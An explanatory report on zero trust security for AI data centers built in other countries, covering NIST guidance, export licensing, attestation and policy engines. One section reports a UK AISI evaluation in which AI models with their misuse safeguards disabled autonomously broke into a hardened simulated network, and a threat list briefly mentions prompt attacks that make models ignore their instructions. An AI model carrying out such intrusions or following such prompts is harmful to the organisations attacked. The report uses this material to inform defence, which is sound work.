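# Zero trust for AI data centers built abroad: verifying identity, tracing hardware and auditing in real time

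## What has to be trusted when an AI data center is built in another country

An AI data center is one or more buildings that house the specialized computers companies use to train AI models and run them for users. Most of these computers are in the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the American share of high-performance AI computing in 2025 at around 75 percent. Companies also build abroad, drawn by cheap energy, quick permits and government money, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). A data center close to its users can also answer them faster.

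An AI data center built abroad puts expensive chips and valuable software under another government's laws, in a building constructed by local contractors. The firm that runs the machines may be neither the seller of the chips nor the owner of the software. Zero trust is a security model that checks each request against current evidence and never grants access because of network location or ownership. It reduces how much all these parties have to be trusted, by an amount that depends on what the data center contains and who has physical access to it.

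### What the building contains

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) sorts the computing equipment into four zones. It is the July 2026 draft of Special Publication 800-239 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards.

The computing zone holds the servers. Each server has several accelerators, chips that do many calculations in parallel. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Very fast links join the accelerators within a rack, and a second network joins the racks, so thousands of chips can work on one model. The storage zone keeps the training data and the models. Users' requests come in through the access zone, where a gateway passes them to the right servers. Administrators configure and monitor everything from the management zone.

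Each server also has a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor on the motherboard. It lets an administrator remotely restart the machine, read its temperature and replace its firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware before the operating system loads. The controller works independently of the operating system, so an intruder who takes control of it can bypass most ordinary defenses. Malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system and other software. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes the management layer, which includes these controllers, as a place from which a compromise can spread across a whole cluster.

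The transformers, generators, pumps and chillers also have to be trusted. Guo and Tomlinson leave power and cooling out of their analysis, along with the building, the site perimeter, the supply chain and the staff, all of which NIST assigns to a companion effort. This is a large omission for a foreign site, because these are the parts local firms are most likely to supply.

### What is worth stealing or sabotaging

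The chips are the obvious target for theft. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that computing equipment accounts for the large majority of a data center's construction cost, and they value a 100-megawatt American site at roughly $10 billion over its life. Some of this equipment is easy to carry off. Brookings notes that smugglers can move a standalone GPU such as Nvidia's H100, while Cerebras's WSE-3 is much harder to steal.

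Someone can take a trained model without moving any hardware, by copying its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The original stays where it was, so the owner may not notice. During training with this many chips, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, so engineers regularly save the model's state in checkpoints they can restart from. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out.

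Users' data is a third target, including the questions people type and the company documents or patient records they send with them. This data can leak without theft if an accelerator's memory is not properly cleared when one customer's job ends, because the next customer on the same chip may be able to read what remains.

Computing time is also valuable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt site can earn nearly $200 million a month from it. A company that cannot legally buy the chips may try to rent them in a third country, which moves no hardware across a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended US chip controls to such rentals in November 2026. Exporters now need a license to supply a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to companies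 based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

An attacker could also sabotage the data center. Cutting the cooling would stop the machines, and everyone would notice. Adding false examples to the training data or altering the model's weights would be harder to notice, because the model would still run, though its answers would be worse.

### The parties

At least eight parties are involved in an AI data center built in another country, though one firm may fill several of the roles. Google, for example, designs accelerators, trains models and runs data centers.

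| Party | What it does | What the others must trust it not to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Designs the accelerators and gives them the secret keys that identify them | Ship a flawed chip, or lose control of the keys |
| Server builder | Assembles chips, boards and controllers into servers | Add or swap a part, or load altered firmware |
| Construction firms | Put up the building, power supply and cooling | Hide a device or a weak point in the structure |
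| Operator | Runs the data center | Read customers' data, alter logs, or let unauthorized parties use the chips |
| Model owner | Supplies the trained model | Misuse the data that users send to it |
| Users | Send questions and data, or run programs of their own | Attack the system, or pass their access on |
| Host state | Makes and enforces the law at the site | Seize equipment, or force the operator to hand over data |
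| Exporting state's licensing authority | Decides whether the chips may leave, and on what terms | Withdraw permission for unrelated political reasons |

### The three-way trust dilemma, and two governments

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" among users, model owners and operators, a phrase they take from *Confidential Computing for AI* by NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips. According to NVIDIA, model owners worry that a data center administrator could copy the model. Users worry that the same administrator could read their data, and that the model owner could keep or leak it. Operators have to run strangers' programs, any of which may be malicious.

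Their interests conflict. An operator would feel safer if it could inspect everything on its machines, which the other two want to prevent. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a cable, but it does not resolve this conflict, because a processor normally has to decrypt data to compute with it, and whoever controls the machine may then be able to read it.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* follows an industry consortium in defining confidential computing as the protection of data in use by running the computation inside hardware-protected memory whose state outsiders can verify. The machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read that memory. NVIDIA says the technique "minimizes who must be trusted", but the chipmaker, which the three-way dilemma leaves out, must still be trusted. NVIDIA sells the hardware, so its account is partly a sales document.

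Building a data center abroad adds two parties, the exporting state and the host state. The exporting state wants to know where the chips are and who is using them. The host state wants its laws to apply, and it has reason to worry that a foreign government could cut off a service its hospitals or ministries depend on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses chip exports, says in its November rule that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider import restrictions and new license requirements against them.

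These demands conflict with the original three. The protection that stops an operator from reading a hospital's records also stops it from seeing what a suspicious customer is computing, which the exporting state would like somebody to be able to see. Guo and Tomlinson name exporters among those who would gain confidence from continuous, real-time compliance results, but the dilemma they describe includes neither government.

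### What a foreign site changes

Many of the dangers exist at home as well. An administrator in Texas can take a bribe, and American data centers also buy parts from around the world. Building abroad changes who can investigate and who can compel cooperation.

The host state's courts and police have authority over the building and the people in it. Brookings observes that governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations, and that even close allies' laws do not always match American interests. An operator's promise to a model owner is less reliable if a local court can override it. The exporting state has no police at the site, and its officials generally need the host's consent to count the chips.

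Someone with physical possession of a machine and enough time alone with it can defeat many of its protections. Abroad, the building crew, guards and repair technicians may all work for firms that neither the exporter nor the model owner chose or vetted. The hardware also travels further, through freight companies, warehouses and customs sheds, and at each stop something could be swapped, copied or lost. War can lengthen the route, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the US-Iranian war of 2026 disrupted the Emirati ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah.

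In the same war, Iranian drones hit three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. The strikes caused structural damage and interrupted the power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Identity checks cannot prevent this kind of harm, and Brookings concludes that an agreement with the host state cannot guarantee the machines' safety either. It also warns that, over time, a host can use its control over facilities that are expensive to move as leverage in a dispute. Brookings has not yet estimated how likely these risks are, and it does not treat them as a reason to rule out foreign sites. Much depends on who operates the site, what runs there and how closely the host's aims match those of the United States.

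### Six stages

Different parties hold the equipment at different points in a site's life, so who must be trusted also changes. That life can be divided into six stages.

1. **Site and construction.** The host state grants permits, and contractors put up the building with its power and cooling. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The chips typically arrive at the end, so for most of this time there is little to steal and much to tamper with.
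2. **Purchase and shipping.** The buyer orders servers, the exporter obtains a license if the law requires one, and a chain of carriers and warehouses moves the goods.
3. **Installation.** Technicians mount the servers in racks, connect them, load firmware and record which machine stands where.
4. **Operation.** The operator's staff run the site, give people accounts, and repair and replace parts.
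5. **Model deployment.** The model owner sends the weights to the site, and users begin to send requests.
6. **Disposal.** Old chips and disks leave the building. Firms replace this equipment every three to six years, and a discarded disk may still hold data, just as an old accelerator may still find a buyer.

The stages overlap. A busy site is running models in one hall while it installs servers in the next and scraps the oldest ones.

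### Checking a machine from a distance

A model owner on another continent cannot look inside a server. Cryptography gives it a partial substitute.

The basic tool is the cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, even the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. Someone who has recorded the hash of the correct firmware can therefore recognize that firmware later without reading it.

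A digital signature shows who vouched for a piece of data. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the hash of the data to produce the signature, and anyone can use the public key to check it. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this data. It does not prove that the data is true, and anyone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures.

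Both tools start from a root of trust inside the machine, a hardware component that everyone assumes works correctly, such as a small security chip on the motherboard. When the server starts, each piece of software computes the hash of the next one before running it. The security chip combines these hashes into one value, which depends on every piece and on their order.

In attestation, the device signs that value and sends it to a distant party. The device includes a random number that this party has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one. NVIDIA describes a way for model owners to use attestation in which the weights reach the data center encrypted. The server produces signed evidence about its protected memory, and an outside service compares the evidence with known good values. If they match, another service releases the decryption key directly into the protected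 memory. An operator who has altered the software should get no key and be unable to read the weights. Attestation covers the device's identity and software, but not the room it is in or the people near it.

### Export licenses and NIST guidance

An export license is a government document that permits a particular export. About 95 percent of American exports do not need one, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses*, but advanced AI chips often do, depending on where they are going and who will use them. The November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that require a license, but it exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the shipments. For chips going to the UAE, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) waives the license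 for the Emirati government and a list of approved companies.

A license covers only the items, uses and parties described in the application, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses*. It may carry conditions, and the applicant must tell the other parties which ones apply to them. The regulation also states that BIS grants licenses based on what applicants tell it, so a license depends on trusting the applicant. These controls do not treat everything of value alike. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule abolished the export control category for AI model weights. That category came from a January 2025 regulation that the government never enforced.

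NIST is part of the Commerce Department, like BIS, but has none of BIS's powers. IEEE's *NIST* describes it as a non-regulatory agency, and private organizations can choose whether to follow its standards, including the draft on AI data centers. NIST took comments on the draft until September 25, 2026. Guo and Tomlinson concede that established standards for AI data center security do not yet exist.

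Voluntary guidance can become binding when somebody with authority adopts it. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, gives two precedents: federal purchasing rules require contractors to implement SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls, and some government purchases require SP 800-161, its supply chain guidance. Those rules don't apply to a foreign operator that sells nothing to the US government. NIST's guidance binds such an operator only if the host state writes it into law, a model owner or chip supplier puts it into a contract, or BIS makes it a condition of the license.

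## What zero trust means and what it still takes on trust

The usual definition of zero trust comes from NIST's Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020). It describes zero trust as a set of ideas meant to "minimize uncertainty in enforcing accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that may already contain an attacker. Least privilege means that a person or program gets only the access its task requires. Rose and colleagues write that an organization can reduce uncertainty but cannot eliminate it.

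Zero trust grew out of dissatisfaction with perimeter security, in which an organization puts firewalls at the edge of its network and gives people broad access once they are inside. An intruder who gets past the firewalls can then move from one machine to the next with little resistance, which is called lateral movement. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicized the case against relying on one static defense around a large network. John Kindervag later coined the name "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester.

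Rose and colleagues use an airport to explain the weakness of a perimeter. Passengers go through one security checkpoint, and after that everyone in the boarding area is trusted equally. They call this area an implicit trust zone. Zero trust moves the checkpoint closer to whatever needs protecting, which makes the zone behind it smaller. The zone never disappears, and it stays very large in a cluster that trains AI models.

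### The seven tenets

Rose and colleagues list seven tenets, which they call an ideal that an organization may not fully reach.

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource. In an AI data center, that includes the checkpoint store, the job scheduler and the baseboard management controllers.
2. All communication needs protection, wherever it starts. A request from a machine inside the building has to meet the same requirements as one from a hotel room.
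3. Access lasts for one session and covers only what the task needs. Permission to use one resource does not carry over to another.
4. Each decision depends on current evidence, such as who is asking, the state of their device, how they have behaved before and whether an attack is under way.
5. The organization monitors the condition of its own devices and of any others that connect to it. It may refuse a device with a known flaw.
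6. Checks come before access and continue during it. Users may have to log in again after a set time, or when they ask for something new or behave unusually.
7. The organization collects as much information as it can about its devices, network and traffic, and uses it to improve its rules.

The tenets cover an organization's own staff and partners but not anonymous members of the public, because a company cannot dictate how strangers set up their laptops. They therefore fit a data center's engineers, contractors and business customers better than they fit people who use a chatbot without an account.

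### Who decides and who enforces

A zero trust system has a policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point, which lets the request through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into two components. The policy engine checks the request against the rules and the evidence, then logs its decision. The policy administrator carries out the decision by sending the enforcement point a command to open or close a connection. The enforcement point is often a gateway directly in front of the resource, sometimes paired with a program on the user's device. These components communicate over a separate channel, the control plane, which ordinary users and machines cannot reach directly.

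The policy engine uses a trust algorithm to weigh evidence. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition on a list. A score-based algorithm calculates a confidence level from weighted pieces of evidence and grants access if that level is above a threshold.

Some algorithms evaluate each request alone, while others also use the person's recent history. Rose and colleagues give the example of a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day. The employee has permission to open any of them, so an algorithm without history would approve every request even if the employee opened more than 100 in a day, while one with history could raise an alert.

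NIST later built working examples. Its cybersecurity center worked with 24 collaborators to prepare a practice guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Special Publication 1800-35). According to a 2023 draft of the guide, the teams built the examples from commercially available technology, which is evidence that an organization can assemble a zero trust system without inventing new products. The guide is for organizations whose staff and partners connect from many places to resources in company buildings and several clouds, a setting quite different from a cluster of thousands of accelerators.

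Cloudflare's *Everything you need to know about NIST’s new guidance in SP 1800-35* describes the guide's design as centered on "enhanced identity governance". Access then depends mainly on the requester's identity and privileges, though the state of the device can also affect the decision. Cloudflare sells zero trust services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. If its description is right, the design relies heavily on accurate identity records, and at a foreign site the operator may keep those records.

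### One request, step by step

Suppose an engineer works for the operator of a data center in Southeast Asia. At 2:40 a.m. a storage cabinet begins to fail, and she asks to copy an American company's model checkpoint from it to another cabinet in the same building. This hypothetical case uses the components Rose and colleagues describe.

A program on her laptop sends the request to the gateway in front of the checkpoint store. The request specifies the file, the action and the destination. The gateway passes it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine then gathers evidence.

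| Evidence | What the policy engine receives | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Her account, her role and a fresh login with a password and a physical key | Whether someone is forcing her to do it |
| Device | The laptop's credentials, its software versions and a signed statement about what it is running | Whether the software has a flaw that nobody has found |
| Location | The laptop's network address and her badge record from the door | Whether she and the laptop are in the same place |
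| Time | The shift roster, which has her on duty | Whether an attacker waited for her shift |
| Purpose | A repair ticket for the failing cabinet | What she will do with the copy |
| Past behavior | Her earlier requests, which include similar repairs | Whether she built up that record on purpose |

Purpose is the weakest of these. Rose and colleagues do not list it among the inputs to the trust algorithm, and no instrument can measure it. A repair ticket is only a substitute, and it is weak evidence if the engineer can write it herself.

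If the engine adds up scores, it can approve a request that has no stated purpose. Suppose it gives the person and the device 0.3 each, purpose 0.2, and location and time 0.1 each, with a threshold of 0.75. A request with full marks on everything except purpose would score 0.8 and pass. For something as valuable as a checkpoint, it would be safer to require a stated purpose, however high the other scores are.

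It would also be reasonable to require a second person, perhaps someone at the American company, to approve any copying of a model's weights. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that data centers require final human approval for critical actions. Their main example is putting a new model into service, but copying the weights could do just as much damage.

Zero trust lets a company deny a request because of where it comes from, but not grant one for that reason alone. One of the sample rules in Rose and colleagues' account denies access from overseas network addresses. If the American company copied that rule from its head office, it would lock out the whole foreign site.

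The policy engine makes the decision, but somebody has to write its rules and run it. If the operator does both, its administrators could approve their own requests. Rose and colleagues note that organizations with remote offices often run the policy engine as a cloud service. The American company could do the same and keep the engine outside the host country, but a broken connection would then stop the site from approving anything, including an urgent repair.

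If the engine approves the request, the policy administrator creates a credential for this session and signals the gateway to open one path. The engineer can read only this checkpoint and send it only to the second cabinet. The engine logs its decision, and a useful entry would include the evidence it used, the version of the rules and the name of the person who approved the copy. The gateway can record how much data moved and where it went.

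The grant ends when the copy is complete. It can also end early if the session times out, she fails to log in again when prompted, or a security alert arrives. If monitoring software finds an unknown program on her laptop halfway through, the policy administrator can have the gateway cut the connection. That stops the rest of the transfer but does not recover the data already copied.

### Three ideas that resemble zero trust

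"Trust but verify" usually means giving access first and checking later. For example, an auditor who reviews the month's transfers may discover a theft three weeks after it happened. A zero trust system checks before giving access and repeats the check while the access lasts. It also keeps logs for later review.

Confidential computing guards against an administrator reading the model from a server's memory after the gateway has let it through. It does not decide which users may send requests to the model or which engineers may copy files. It can work alongside zero trust, because the policy engine can use a signed statement from the protected hardware as evidence.

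Zero trust also differs from general suspicion, because a good zero trust system should approve most honest requests quickly. Refusing every request from a foreign office applies a fixed rule about location, which is close to the perimeter thinking that zero trust replaced. Rose and colleagues point out that an agency could cut a resource off from the network and allow access only through a connected terminal, but they consider this too restrictive in most cases. They also warn that constant demands to log in again make a system hard to use.

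### Why assume that someone is already inside?

A test published in December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, suggests that it is reasonable to assume a breach even in a well-run data center. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs.

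The network, called Zero Energy, imitated a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, without deliberately adding a way in, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network had separate areas for corporate work, management and research. Its defenses included single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on each machine.

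Each model started with a connection to the network but no valid account. Its task was to obtain the stored hash of the research area's administrator password and so gain control of the Windows machines there. AISI gave the models only this goal. They formed hypotheses about the defenses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

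Several conditions made the attack easier. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, so a member of the public would not have had the same help. No security team was watching or responding. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud identity service, which Zorz notes is unlike most real organizations.

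AISI also misconfigured the router, which let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network and reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. This makes the test weaker evidence of how well the outer defenses would have held. It also shows why a network should not trust a connection just because it has an internal address.

The result supports assuming a breach more than it supports any particular defense. Encrypted internal traffic and single sign-on are common parts of a zero trust system, and they did not keep the models out. Active monitoring, which the last three tenets all depend on, was missing. AISI did not measure how much a security team would have helped.

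Attacks outside the laboratory have so far been less inventive. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses. For the owner of a data center that costs billions of dollars, the most worrying figure may be the price of an attempt, because at $168 a run an attacker can afford to fail many times.

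### Checks inside a training cluster

Training a model seems to conflict with least privilege. Guo and Tomlinson describe how a training job reads an enormous dataset in large batches. Because the job needs every file, asking permission for each one would make no sense.

The data center can check the job instead. Before the job starts, the policy engine can examine who submitted it, which program it will run and which dataset it needs. The job then receives its own identity, with permission to read that dataset and write checkpoints to one place. The permission expires when the job ends. The engineer who submitted the job does not need permission to read the data herself. This is consistent with the third tenet, which requires a decision for each session. Rose and colleagues accept that the check may have happened "sometime recently" rather than immediately before each action.

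A malicious program inside an approved job could still read everything the job can read. Guo and Tomlinson suggest that high-security data centers limit the rate at which data can enter and leave, which could reduce the damage. A one-terabyte checkpoint would take 80 seconds to send at 100 gigabits per second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, long enough for somebody to notice. The limit would also delay legitimate transfers, so it suits a site that rarely needs to send large files out.

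Zero trust is harder to apply to traffic between accelerators. During training, each accelerator processes part of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The accelerators then combine their results and repeat the process throughout the run. Guo and Tomlinson describe sudden bursts of traffic among tens of thousands of accelerators, on networks designed for very high bandwidth and very short delays. Many of these networks use remote direct memory access, in which one machine reads or writes another's memory without going through its operating system. Checking every message against a policy engine would make training too slow to be practical.

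The data center can make its checks at other points:

- **The node.** A server has to prove its identity and show that it is running approved software before it can join the job.
- **The network segment.** Switches restrict the job's servers to their own part of the network, so they cannot reach another customer's machines.
- **The boundary.** A gateway checks everything that enters or leaves the segment.

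The third arrangement is close to what Rose and colleagues call an enclave. They acknowledge that the gateway protects the group as a whole but may not be able to protect each machine in it. In a large training run, the implicit trust zone may therefore contain thousands of accelerators for weeks at a time. One compromised server inside it could corrupt the results that all the others use.

As a partial remedy, the operator could check every server again whenever a hardware failure forces a restart from a checkpoint, with little extra disruption. An attacker who entered just after a restart could still remain in the system until the next one.

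### The regress objection

A more basic objection is that zero trust cannot live up to its name. The argument goes as follows:

1. Every decision to grant access relies on some components to supply evidence and on another to weigh it.
2. Any of these components could be faulty or under an attacker's control.
3. An organization can either check a component by means of another component or accept it unchecked.
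4. The chain of checks has to end somewhere.
5. The organization therefore accepts at least one component unchecked.

The objection concludes that zero trust moves trust from one place to another without removing it.

Zero trust still has to take some things on trust. One is the hardware root of trust, which Guo and Tomlinson call "inherently trusted". Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an administrator who can edit the policy engine's rules may be able to make unapproved changes, and that a compromised policy administrator could open access to anyone. They also point out that zero trust products often lack common standards, so leaving a vendor that has a security failure may be very expensive.

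Two components could check each other, which would make the chain a circle with no end and might avoid the fourth premise. The organization would still have to trust that the two will not fail together, and joint failure is a real risk if the same company made both. The argument seems sound as far as its fifth line.

Moving trust is still useful. An organization that relies on a perimeter has to trust every person and device inside it. With zero trust, it relies on far fewer components, which it can choose, inspect and duplicate. Rose and colleagues recommend logging and auditing every change to the policy engine's configuration, and no organization could examine everything its staff do that closely. However, an attacker who captures the policy engine gains far more than one who captures a laptop.

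Guo and Tomlinson address the same tension in a section headed "Zero-Trust vs. Nurturing Trust", where they recommend both. Zero trust removes assumptions about people, devices and networks, while a hardware root of trust and confidential computing give grounds for relying on the machine itself. This is a sensible answer to the regress because, if the chain of checks has to end, it should end in something that is hard to alter.

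Whether zero trust prevents an attacker who has compromised one component from stealing the model depends on the component. It may stop an attacker who has compromised one engineer's laptop, but not one who has compromised a policy administrator that can open the checkpoint store.

Moving trust also affects the parties to a foreign data center differently. A model owner that relies on a security chip depends less on the operator's local administrators and more on the chipmaker, although local staff can still physically reach the chip. The exporting state will probably welcome this shift if the chipmaker is one of its own companies, but the host state may see it as a loss of control to a foreign firm.

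### Zero trust as a rule for exports

Some writers want governments to apply zero trust to export controls. In the Korea Economic Institute's *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute*, trade compliance specialist ChangHee Kim argues that export law still concentrates on shipments and documents, although a foreign engineer can gain much of the same capability by logging in to a GPU cluster. Kim proposes zero trust as a "policy logic" in which governments would agree on principles and software would turn them into access rules. The rules would set which nationalities and project types may use which clusters, how much computing they may use and what monitoring applies.

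Kim focuses mainly on South Korean companies that invest in American data centers. US law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and South Korea has its own controls. The same act may therefore break both countries' rules or fall outside both. Kim would apply the strictest checks to sensitive models, advanced training and military uses. Research with trusted allied institutions would face lighter checks and more auditing afterward.

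Part of the zero trust concept also applies to exported chips. With a conventional export license, the authorities decide once, before the goods leave. An access rule can apply every time someone uses the chips, and the authorities can withdraw permission when the evidence changes. Zero trust improved on the firewall in the same way.

The lighter treatment of allies fits zero trust less well. Rose and colleagues allow stricter rules for more sensitive resources, so a low-risk project can reasonably face fewer checks. But reducing checks because an institution belongs to an allied country substitutes the institution's status for current evidence. Trusting the institution first and checking it afterward is "trust but verify", not zero trust, though it may still be good policy because strict checks cost money and can annoy friendly governments. Nationality raises a similar problem, since it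 can be one piece of evidence among several but doesn't show what a person is doing now.

Many terms in an export license are also hard for software to apply. A policy engine can count the hours a customer uses a cluster, but it cannot easily determine whether a model that analyzes satellite images is for farmers or for an army. Somebody has to judge the purpose, as with the engineer's repair ticket, and the customer has more reason to lie than the engineer does.

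The largest difference is who has authority. Rose and colleagues write for an organization that owns its resources and sets the rules for them, and they note that such an organization cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders. An AI data center abroad has at least two governments, an operator and a model owner, each with a claim to set the rules. Kim recommends that the United States and South Korea form a joint working group to develop shared standards, which is plausible between close allies. Elsewhere, the governments would first have to agree on who runs the policy engine and who may change its rules. Even then, the host state could order the operator to disconnect the policy engine.

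## Which guidance applies at each stage, from construction to disposal

Most of the guidance available for writing the policy engine's rules comes from NIST, and none of it covers an AI data center's whole life, from construction to disposal. Draft SP 800-239, the July 2026 analysis of AI data center security, comes closest, but it covers the computers much better than the building.

### What the NIST draft covers

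The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. Guo and Tomlinson began that work by comparing AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already had guidance. Their draft is a threat analysis with basic recommendations. It sets few specific requirements, so an auditor could not use it as a checklist.

The four zones (computing, storage, access and management) come from the supercomputer guidance, but the access and management zones handle more in an AI data center. The access zone is more exposed because it receives a stream of outside requests and exchanges data with other organizations' systems. Its gateway, which Guo and Tomlinson call "a critical security chokepoint", can filter content, limit how many requests a customer sends, and record questions and answers. The management zone has more users, data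 and rules to monitor, typically through a security operations center that watches the whole site for attacks.

The draft lists 14 threats and challenges, several of which start with users. A user can write a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its instructions, or flood the site with requests that take a lot of computing. Someone who queries a model on a large scale can train a cheaper imitation on its answers (known as distillation). Customers who share hardware may try to break out of the virtual machines that separate them from one another.

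The draft also covers threats from the equipment, including malicious firmware and attacks on accelerators. Researchers have shown that Rowhammer-style attacks, which flip bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells, work on GPUs and can make a model much less accurate. Chips can also fail by accident. In silent data corruption, a defective processor produces a wrong result without reporting an error, and many defective chips pass factory testing.

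Suppliers and staff can do harm too. In December 2022, attackers targeted PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, through a malicious component named torchtriton. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders alongside employees and contractors, because the agents act on their own inside the system.

The rest of the list covers the size of the sites, the quality and origin of training data, compliance with privacy law, attackers who use AI, and training runs that span several data centers. A company that links a foreign site to one at home would send training traffic across borders, where others could try to intercept it.

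Guo and Tomlinson make six recommendations in response. They want operators to protect the access zone, monitor and log activity, and combine zero trust with trustworthy hardware. They also call for human approval of critical actions, training jobs that can survive equipment failures, and security testing from the start of a project. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* notes that under the draft, operators, users and model owners share responsibility for security, but operators carry more of it. Abroad, the operator may be the party that an American model owner or regulator can influence least.

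### What the draft leaves out

NIST left the site, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related effort, which leaves some of the listed threats unaddressed. For example, Guo and Tomlinson warn that hostile states could put back doors into servers, but none of their recommendations explains how a buyer should vet a supplier.

NIST does not seem to have published anything from the related effort by early December 2026, but it did discuss the subject at a virtual workshop in July. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* lists construction, power, personnel and the supply chain among the workshop's topics. According to the agenda (NIST, 2026), Tomlinson was due to present a framework for an AI data center security standard. Speakers from the SL5 Task Force, a group outside NIST, had two proposals for sites that must withstand attacks by nation-states. One,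 AI705, would adapt Intelligence Community Directive 705, which governs the rooms where US officials handle their most sensitive intelligence.

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), the September draft of SP 800-82 Revision 4, covers some of the same topics. OT is equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, such as pumps, chillers and electronic door locks. The draft expands the guide's coverage of building automation and adds advice on applying zero trust. NIST took comments on it until November 30. The guide also covers waterworks, farms and freight railways, and NIST has not presented it as a companion that supplies what SP 800-239 leaves out.

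SP 800-239 does not seem to have changed since comments closed on September 25. In late August, NIST's publication record for Guo and Tomlinson's draft still listed only the July version. NIST took nine months to finish its supercomputer overlay after comments closed. At that pace, the final SP 800-239 would appear around June 2027.

### Guidance for related problems

That supercomputer overlay is SP 800-234, by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026). An overlay adapts security controls from a general catalog to one kind of system. This one starts from NIST's moderate baseline, a set of controls for systems whose compromise would do serious but not catastrophic harm. It adapts 60 controls to supercomputers, including those that train AI models, and is meant to avoid slowing the machines down. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* announced the final version on May 4, 2026.

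Guo and Tomlinson intend to build on this overlay, but a moderate baseline may be too low for a foreign site that holds a leading AI model. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from NIST's high-impact baseline and documenting where AI hardware needs something different.

The foundation's February 2026 gap analysis examined widely used standards, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, a common type of audit for service companies. It concluded that these standards work well in the settings they were designed for, but that nobody designed them for AI training. It found six main gaps:

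- **Traffic.** Standards concentrate on data that enters or leaves a site. In a training cluster, most of the traffic runs between accelerators, where there is often no point at which to inspect it.
- **Management systems.** An intruder here can reach the whole cluster.
- **Suppliers.** So few companies make the key hardware that buyers have little power to demand better security.
- **Checkpoints.** Existing standards do not adequately cover access to these portable copies of a model, or their integrity.
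- **Detection and response.** Ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data, and shutting down a cluster to contain an intruder wastes expensive computing time.
- **Physical security.** Data center standards rarely ask for enough protection against emanations, the faint electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off and that an eavesdropper may be able to pick up.

The foundation considered only sites where one company owns everything and trains its own models. It expects other forms of ownership to complicate the problem, and a foreign site with a separate operator, model owner and set of customers would probably have more gaps.

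*Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the US think tank New America, divides AI data center security into six layers: hardware and computing, networks and storage, models and data, software and applications, physical access, and geopolitics. It calls for technical measures, corporate policies and national governance across these layers. The last two layers include site guards and the host government, both of which SP 800-239 omits.

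New America also recommends implementing existing research and standards, which sounds more optimistic than the foundation's finding that the common standards do not fit. The two are consistent if companies start from existing standards and write new controls for the accelerators. However, the six layers describe parts of a data center, so they do not specify when in a project to check each part.

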